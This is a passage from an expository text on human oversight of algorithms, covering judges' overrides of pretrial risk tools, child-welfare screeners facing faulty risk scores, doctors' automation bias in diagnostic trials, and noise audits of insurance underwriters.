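| High score | 10 | 2 | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 9 out of 80, or 11.25%. An analyst who uses only known outcomes would estimate the algorithm's rate from the low-scoring defendants the judge released. That gives 7 out of 70, or 10%, so the overrides seem to have done harm.

But following the algorithm would also have meant releasing the ten low-scoring defendants whom the judge detained. If the judge had noticed real warning signs and five of the ten would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 12 out of 80, or 15%, and the overrides prevented three incidents. If none of the ten would have committed misconduct, the rate would have been 7 out of 80, and the overrides caused two incidents. We can't tell from this judge's records how many of the ten would have committed misconduct.

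Analysts often make an assumption about what detained defendants would have done if released. Steging and Zbiegień compared five such assumptions, including that every detained defendant would have appeared in court and that none would have. No one can verify these assumptions, and changing the assumption sometimes altered a model's predictions more than changing the model did. Angelova and colleagues show how little can be learned from the records alone. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

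### Using other judges to fill the gap

The cases of more lenient judges contain the missing information. Suppose a second judge handles 100 similar defendants and releases all 80 with low scores, and 12 of those 80 commit misconduct. If defendants were assigned to judges at random, this is good evidence that the algorithm's misconduct rate in the example is about 15%.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used this idea to compare judges with an algorithm in New York City. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study's simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than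 concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

That study asked whether an algorithm could beat judges working alone. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges who see an algorithm's recommendation improve on it when they override it. They used 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, handled by 62 judges. The court runs day and night and its judges rotate, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, it is close to chance who gets which judge. The method has three steps:

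1. Estimate the missing outcomes. Take all defendants at or below a certain score. For each judge, plot the share of them the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where nobody's outcome is missing. The height of the line there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free.
2. Repeat this for many score cut-offs. Each cut-off corresponds to a different release rate, so together they show what misconduct rate the algorithm would produce at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
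3. Subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's own release rate from the judge's actual misconduct rate. A positive result means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

The third step separates skill from leniency. Suppose the algorithm would produce 12% misconduct when releasing 70% of defendants and 14% when releasing 90%. A judge who releases 90% and has 14% misconduct has ranked defendants by risk as well as the algorithm does, while a judge who releases 70% and has the same misconduct rate has ranked them worse. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier but releases a different share of defendants will always get a difference of zero, so the difference doesn't measure whether a judge releases too many or too few people.

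The extended line is the weak point, because the researchers have to guess its shape beyond the most lenient judges. They tried a curve instead of a straight line and got similar results. They also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the overrides did

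Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, from about 13.5% to 15.9%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

The average is the most precise of these results, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The share of judges who did no better than random has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The share who beat the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, so it could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

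If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people they did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies a rate of only about 9% among those they detained, so they may have been jailing the safer defendants. The gap is only slightly larger than the standard error, so it could be chance. Releasing everyone would still increase the total number of incidents, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

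Luck explained only part of the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from their earlier cases to be one point worse than the algorithm were, on average, 0.69 points worse in their later cases.

Results for individual judges are still very uncertain. The judges released about 500 defendants each on average, so a typical judge's misconduct rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, which is larger than the average harm from overrides. A court that wants to let only its best judges override would have trouble identifying them from three years of cases.

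### What the better judges did differently

To compare stronger and weaker judges, Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as weaker if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. They put all the other judges in the stronger group, so that group includes some who probably didn't beat the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. The researchers then built a model of each group's decisions from those facts, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The two models performed almost identically. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians had, while the stronger judges did better than theirs. So the gap between the groups probably comes from how they used facts the algorithm doesn't use, which are the kind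 of private information that the pairing test for emergency doctors is meant to detect.

Weaker judges more often detained people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also more often released people whose reports noted aggravating factors, although these did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the weaker ones reported giving more weight to race, while the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

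Weaker judges also seem to have reacted more strongly after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Such a case gave almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had ordered the release. Over the following four shifts, release rates fell by 5.6 points among weaker judges and did not fall among stronger ones, though the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

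The stronger judges also relied less on money bail and more on supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, and orders to stay away from victims. If those conditions prevent misconduct, some of these judges' advantage came from changing defendants' behavior rather than from predicting it better.

Judges' performance had no significant relationship with years of experience, a law degree, or a past career as a prosecutor. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics, so it may be a coincidence.

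Experience didn't help, perhaps because judges can decide thousands of cases and still get little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. A judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to another judge. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges regularly about released defendants who committed misconduct. Judges would need to hear about those who behaved well too, or they might only learn to detain more people.

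### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions about algorithms in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). They ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and criminal history. The judge saw the tool's scores and recommendation in a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases.

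Randomising who gets a recommendation deals with part of the selective labels problem. The groups with and without recommendations should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, so researchers can see that they behaved well, or unnecessary cash bail, so researchers can't tell that they would have behaved well without it. If recommendations raise the share who get a signature bond and behave well by two percentage points, they must lower the share who get unnecessary cash bail by two points. Researchers can therefore measure the change in unnecessary cash bail without knowing how much there was to begin with.

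The tool's recommendations had little effect on the judge's decisions. The decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen them and in 76% when the judge had. The share of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made every decision. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, an open language model. The Llama 3 result is weak evidence about current language models, because they are far more capable and Llama 3 received only the facts that go into the score.

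Whether the tool was worse overall depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For new arrests, the judge was clearly better only if imposing unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio the result is unclear, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in a longer draft that the tool also made significantly more mistakes in total when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent crime.

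These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Still, random assignment makes the finding about recommendations more trustworthy than most evidence on this question.

### Why the studies disagree

There is less conflict than there seems to be. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had seen a recommendation with the algorithm alone, and never measured judges without it. Recommendations could fail to improve decisions, as in Dane County, while overrides make them worse than the algorithm's. The real disagreement is about whether the algorithm alone would beat the judge:

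| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |
| Tool | Built and updated locally | Public Safety Assessment |
| Strictness of the algorithm | Matched to each judge | As its designers set it |
| Algorithm alone | Better than about 90% of judges | More unnecessary cash bail than the judge |

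The tool's greater strictness probably explains much of this result. Among the Dane County cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. Imposing cash bail on many more people leads to more unnecessary bail, unless nearly all of the additional people would have been arrested again. The tool might have ranked defendants at least as well as the judge and still produced this result. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two at the same rate of cash bail, as Angelova and colleagues did with release rates.

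The Dane County comparison is still the right one for a county considering whether to follow the tool's recommendations as they stand. The mid-Atlantic results do not show that every court could improve its decisions by handing them to whatever tool it has bought.

The outcomes also differ in meaning. A "wrong" cash bail decision in Dane County didn't always mean jail, because some defendants paid and went home. The mid-Atlantic city had tested its algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times, which may have made it more accurate there than a national tool would be.

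### When only the recommendation changes

A recommendation combines a prediction, such as a risk score, with a decision about how much risk to accept. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the two using a change of law in Kentucky. Court officers there already calculated a score from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). The scoring method did not change, and high-risk defendants got no recommendation.

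Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose about 15 percentage points from 31%. It did not rise in the same way for high-risk defendants, whose cases show what would probably have happened without a recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase may come from judges learning it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjustment for this, the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. The increase was also about 15 points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk would have been obvious to any judge.

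Albright proposes that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have been harmless. Selective labels therefore give judges a reason to be strict, and a recommendation to release lets them share the blame with the legislature. The tennis umpires who began calling doubtful balls in may have been responding to a similar pressure, since one kind of reversal caused them more trouble than the other. The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright could not observe what judges feared.

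Kentucky's cut-off was also a political choice. It covered 90% of defendants, while judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. A cut-off at a score of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Many overrides may therefore reflect disagreement with the cut-off rather than disagreement about a defendant's risk, and we can't tell the two apart by simply counting overrides.

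### Aims other than prediction

A judge might knowingly release a riskier defendant who has children at home. Counting this release as a prediction error would be unfair, and critics often object that studies do so when they score judges by misconduct alone.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in their city allows judges to consider a defendant's circumstances only where they bear on the risk of misconduct. Judges receive explicit instructions not to pursue other aims. To allow for judges caring more about some kinds of misconduct than others, the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The figure was at least 74% in separate analyses by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. The judges who did worse did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who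 were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

This reply is a good answer to whether judges are doing the job the law gives them. It explains less convincingly why they fall short, since a judge can disobey the law out of sympathy and still predict well. The subgroup results make sympathy a less likely explanation, but they don't cover family circumstances. The reply also wouldn't work for sentencing, where judges may legally consider punishment and deterrence. Angelova and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply there.

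Averages can also hide a few very useful overrides. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests letting judges override an algorithm when its data contain errors or a case is unusual. For example, a judge may notice that a conviction attributed to the defendant belongs to someone else with the same name. The judge should be able to override the algorithm in that case, even if most overrides do harm.

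A court could ask judges to record a reason for every override and then compare results by reason. It can observe those results directly only when a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining. When a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, the court will again have to use similar defendants whom other judges released to estimate what that person would have done if released.

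## Child-abuse hotline staff and doctors: noticing when the machine is wrong

A judge who knows that an algorithm has counted someone else's conviction against a defendant should override it, but the judge has to notice the mistake first. Many organisations keep a person in charge of a system to catch such mistakes, and some laws require human review for the same reason. A person's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how well they will catch a machine's errors, because that is a separate skill.

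### Corrected and spoiled recommendations

Two rates describe that skill. The correction rate is the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that the person corrects. The spoiling rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the person replaces with wrong answers.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly, and asks how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The two accuracy figures don't settle this. Suppose the system advises on 1,000 patients, and two doctors, each right 80% of the time when working alone, review all of its advice:

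| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected, out of 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Right recommendations spoiled, out of 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Correct final answers, out of 1,000 | 870 | 921 |

Doctor A catches twice as many errors as Doctor B but leaves patients worse off than the system alone would, because there are so many right recommendations to spoil. If c is the correction rate, s the spoiling rate and m the machine's accuracy, a reviewer improves on the machine only if:

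c / s > m / (1 − m)

When a machine is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves on it only if their correction rate is more than 9 times their spoiling rate. Doctor A's ratio is 6 and Doctor B's is 30, so only Doctor B helps. If an upgrade made the machine right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and Doctor B would do more harm than good with the same two rates as before. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection. The correction rate is the reviewer's sensitivity to errors, and false alarms matter more as errors become rarer.

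Real reviewers can fall on either side of this line. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions for rating 40 mammograms, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, so they rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. Very experienced readers rejected about 18% of the right suggestions and corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones.

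At those rates, very experienced readers would get between 28 and 29 of the 40 mammograms right, about the same as the 28 they would get right by accepting every suggestion. Inexperienced readers would get about 25 right. If only 4 of the 40 suggestions had been wrong, even the very experienced readers would have got only about 31 right, compared with 36 for the system alone. Trusting a system too little also leads to mistakes, as when arbitrators in British breast screening rejected many of a system's correct flags.

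### The fault in Allegheny County

Screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from government records on everyone connected with the call. For each child, two models estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance of another call to the hotline. The tool converts these into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

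The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the facts the tool used. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the tool arrived. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

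If the screeners had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was right. They didn't:

| What the screen showed | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Those that should not have had it | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Those that should have scored higher | Almost 60% |
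| Score of 11 to 15 | Others | About 30% |

Screeners were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated about the same share of cases that should have been labelled "mandatory" whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. But they still investigated more than half of the cases labelled "mandatory" by mistake. They overrode 43% of these mistaken labels, which is not much higher than the 34% they overrode among all "mandatory" labels.

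The "right" score in this study is the one the tool should have displayed, and that score can be wrong about a child. The investigations provide some independent support for the "right" scores. Among families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low and for 15% of the others. Because of selective labels, these figures can't show how many endangered children the screeners missed.

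The screeners did take the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after adopting it, but among the cases the tool would correctly label "mandatory", the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

None of this proves that any screener thought "this score is wrong". A screener who formed a view from the call and the records, then gave the score some weight, would produce the same pattern without noticing an error. That is good enough for the family, but it won't lead anyone to repair the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. They also point out that screeners might then have relied on those inputs and stopped checking the original records, which would have made things worse.

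### What the screeners knew

The screeners had information from the call, which the tool did not use. They could also open the county's records, which showed a family's history correctly even if the tool had counted it as zero. They had learned to make these decisions before there was a score, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider all three important, and ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

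The screeners could still see facts that the fault had removed from the tool's inputs, and people are unusually able to correct this kind of error. They would find it much harder to notice that a tool had the right facts but weighted them wrongly, because nothing in the records would contradict the tool's output.

The direction of an error may also affect whether people correct it. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly short but discount those that were too long. The hotline staff, by contrast, were better at correcting errors when the correction meant more intervention. Reviewers may correct an error most readily when the machine's answer conflicts with what they were already inclined to do.

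### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers can't deliberately give a child-abuse hotline false scores, but they can give doctors false advice about patients in written cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave such advice to 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians included nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as doctors, and each judged nine patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Compared with working unaided, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. If those figures held in practice, about 72% of the predictions a hospital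 used would have to be ordinary ones for its clinicians to be as accurate, on average, as they were unaided.

A doctor might eventually recognise a biased model's mistake because the model repeats it, but there is less chance of that with isolated errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted such errors. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

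*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The recommended diagnosis was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and the recommendation cited an electrical test of the muscles that the case description did not include.

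Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the sound group and 76.1% in the flawed group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, physicians in the flawed group were right in only about 62% of the cases with them.

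### A system that gets steadily worse

Those trials tested whether doctors could catch individual errors. A hospital also needs somebody to notice when a system that used to work has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI assistance. They describe all 48 as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The participants learned beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Over four blocks of ten recordings, its accuracy was 90%, 60%, 50% and then zero. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

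Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Since every recommendation in the last block was wrong, participants corrected the system 58% of the time.

In the first block, the system was right about nine recordings out of ten and participants were right about roughly eight. They must therefore have answered wrongly on between about 10% and 21% of the recordings the system got right, depending on how often they corrected its mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and system together either beat the system or do no worse than the person alone. Participants did worse than the system while it worked and worse than unaided people once it had deteriorated.

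Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Half of the participants had recorded their own answer before seeing each recommendation. The accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but participants' confidence in them fell faster than their trust in the system. They seem to have taken the growing disagreement as evidence that they were wrong themselves.

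### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Participants in the heart-sound trial had to judge the system without learning which recordings were abnormal, but the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) saw the result of each decision. In two experiments with 105 and 118 doctors, each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups of patients responded identically to the drug.

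In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, so they withheld a useful drug from many people without good reason. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Doctors rated its effectiveness at 67.6 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, but the correct rating was zero for both.

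The label affected which outcomes the doctors saw. In the second experiment, they treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients on average and would have seen about 16 of them recover. About 5 of the 7 or so untreated patients also recovered, which is a similar rate. Doctors could test the label, but they had to leave more patients untreated and compare the two recovery rates.

Vinas and colleagues also asked the first group how reliable they thought the system was. Their answers did not predict how often they gave the drug to either group of patients, so asking staff whether they trust a system may be a poor way to measure how much they rely on it.

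### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help doctors notice when a system is wrong. They randomly assigned about half of their clinicians to see which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. These pictures did little to reduce the harm from the biased predictions.

An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the machine is wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that saliency maps, the explanations it tested, changed from one hospital to another but did not identify the wrong answers. For one type of model, maps that looked more plausible went with correct answers at one hospital and with errors at another. They would mislead a doctor at the second hospital who had learned to read them at the first.

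Written explanations might do more harm, because a fluent argument or a list of citations could persuade doctors whether or not the answer is right. Doctors would then accept more advice, both correct and wrong. A hospital that measured only how often its doctors accepted correct advice would judge the explanations a success and miss the harm.

The reader's expertise may matter more than the explanation. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues gave AI explanations of skin conditions to members of the public and to primary care doctors. The public showed more automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. More experienced mammogram readers also did better, but experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) also cites older work in which experienced physicians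 failed to overrule 33% to 48% of wrong computer advice on mammograms.

### Training

The trial in Pakistan shows that AI errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training about AI. The trial can't show whether the training helped because, as Bihorac notes, everyone took the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. To find out, researchers would have to assign the course at random and then give everyone the same flawed advice.

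Practice at reasoning through cases might help more than lessons about AI. Bihorac describes a randomised study of Chinese medical students in which one AI tool prompted students to explain their reasoning and another gave answers on request. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of students who had started with the questioning tool solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result comes from one case, and more than a fifth of the students were missing from the analysis. The study also tested diagnosis without AI, which is easier to teach than recognising a mistake that AI presents confidently.

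### Who should answer first

Another popular remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The heart-sound trial randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the machine's answer, and the order made no difference overall. In the last block, where the system was always wrong, those who answered first did worse, at 52% against 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so answering first may not have hurt them, but there is no sign that it protected them.

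Committing to an answer first doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In the last block, participants who answered first were less accurate after seeing the recommendations than before. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), throat specialists judged patients' conditions before and after seeing the output of a model that analysed voice recordings. Their accuracy improved on average, but this benefit depended strongly on whether the model was right, and they remained less accurate than the model alone. The output also showed how closely the model's readings of overlapping recordings agreed, but the specialists' improvement did not vary with that agreement.

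The most direct comparison of having a chatbot answer before or after the physician is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues at Stanford, Microsoft and other institutions. In the trial, 70 American physicians worked on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI answered first. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the physician answering first to 7.6 in favour of the AI answering first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

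This is weaker support for letting the chatbot go first than it seems. GPT-4 averaged 87% on its own, so any arrangement that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors, and the same arrangement could do the most damage when the advice is bad. (An earlier Stanford trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, had all 50 of its physicians answer before they saw AI advice, so it can't show which order is better.)

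Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's diagnoses influenced GPT-4's, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, and 3% of the time when it was not. A physician who pastes in three suspected diagnoses and gets the same three back may take this for confirmation when GPT-4 is partly repeating the physician's input.

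Recording the doctor's answer first is still worthwhile, because a hospital can use it to monitor the system as well as to combine the two judgements. If a hospital's system deteriorated like the one in the heart-sound trial, the doctors' first answers would differ from its answers more and more often. The hospital could see this and investigate, even if none of its doctors had noticed.

### Why the hotline staff seem to have done better

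Some of the contrast comes from how researchers measured success. The Allegheny study compared decisions under wrong scores with decisions under right ones, while most of the trials compared doctors under wrong advice with doctors who had good advice or none. Nobody knows how the screeners would have handled the same calls without a score. The screeners overrode 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, and participants in the last heart-sound block corrected 58% of the wrong recommendations. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but both groups caught some errors and missed others.

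The most important real difference is probably that the hotline staff had independent information: the call and the correct records. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, and suitable access to knowledge about them. Doctors in the heart-sound trial could override any recommendation, but they had only the same short recording that the system was supposed to have analysed. Information alone isn't enough, though. The physicians in Pakistan could read about the antibodies on the page, and many still seem to have accepted wrong advice.

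The systems also produced different kinds of output. A recommendation of "abnormal" answers the doctor's question, whereas a screener who sees a risk score of 14 must still decide whether to investigate, based also on what the caller said, whether there was a recent investigation and how many investigators are free. Having to make that decision gives the screener more reason to look at the rest of the evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is an answer to be found, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, which is the kind of task the hotline staff had.

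It is harder to tell whether experience with the tool explains the contrast. The screeners had used theirs for months and had done the job without it, while participants in the heart-sound trial were told that the system was 96% accurate and had 40 recordings in which to find out that it wasn't. More time might have helped them, or it might have made them complacent, since a real system could work well for a year before failing. Feedback doesn't explain the contrast, because the doctors who saw 60 fictitious patients got faster and clearer feedback than any hotline could provide.

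But those doctors were treating an imaginary disease and knew nothing about each patient except the AI's label. Vinas and colleagues warn that the task may be too artificial to generalise from, and that the doctors probably assumed somebody had already validated the system. Doctors with a real patient in front of them might check more carefully, but they would also be more tired and hurried than volunteers in a quiet room. The trials could therefore overstate or understate how well doctors notice the AI's mistakes.

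An organisation can test its own staff at their usual work to find out which result they resemble. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many reviewers catch. Waiting for natural errors would take too long, because a system that is right 99% of the time makes only about 10 in 1,000 recommendations. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the correction rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. The same test has to count the correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. Planted errors should be fairly rare, so that reviewers don't become more suspicious than usual. The organisation should also use past cases or intercept the decisions before they affect a patient or a child.

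## Underwriters and admissions readers: judgement with no recorded right answer

An organisation can plant errors among a machine's recommendations only if it knows the right answers. Insurance underwriters, who set the price of covering a risk, mostly don't have right answers to check against. A policy may run for years without a claim or produce a huge one in its first month, and neither outcome shows whether the premium was right. Admissions readers at a selective university are in a worse position, because the university chooses a class with several aims at once, and there may be no single right answer about any applicant.

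Without a recorded right answer, testers can still check whether experts agree with each other about the same case, whether one expert gives the same answer when shown the case again, and whether an irrelevant fact changes the judgement. One example, from a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and the strategy professor Olivier Sibony, is that judges' sentences can vary with the temperature outside. Testers can recognise this as a flaw without knowing what the right sentence would be.

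### The insurance company's noise audit

Kahneman became interested in disagreement between experts while consulting for a large insurance company, where he had the idea for what he now calls a noise audit. He explains how it worked in two interviews, *Transcript* (Ritholtz, 2021) and Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. The steps are roughly these:

1. Choose a judgement that interchangeable employees make, so that a customer could get any of them.
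2. Have people who know the work write realistic cases. At the insurer, executives with underwriting expertise did this.
3. Give all the employees the same cases and ask each of them, separately, for a precise figure.
4. For each pair of employees, divide the difference between their figures by the average of the two, and find the typical result.
5. Compare this with the difference that managers say they expect.

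The median difference between underwriters' quotes was 55%, which is the gap between $725 and $1,275. The insurer's executives typically expected about 10%, the gap between $950 and $1,050, and so did 828 executives from various industries, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%.

As with the nurse who judged the same charts twice, disagreement alone proves error, because at least one of the quotes of $725 and $1,275 must be wrong by $275 or more. These errors don't cancel out across customers, because an insurer that overcharges one customer and undercharges another may lose the first one's business and lose money on the second.

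The 55% comes from written cases at one company, and underwriters might take more care with real policies. Even so, the executives underestimated how much their own staff disagreed by a factor of five. Kahneman's explanation is that underwriters get almost no feedback and agree with themselves, so they grow more confident.

Organisations can also hide disagreement without meaning to. Kahneman describes a university whose admissions officers used to judge each application separately before sharing their opinions. They switched to giving their opinions in sequence because the old method produced so much disagreement. Later readers could then follow earlier ones, so the university saw less disagreement but learned less from each additional reader.

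### Level, pattern and occasion

*Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book they wrote with Kahneman, divides this variation into three kinds. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, such as when one underwriter generally charges more than another. Pattern noise arises when people respond differently to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgement of the same case at different times.

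Suppose two underwriters price three policies:

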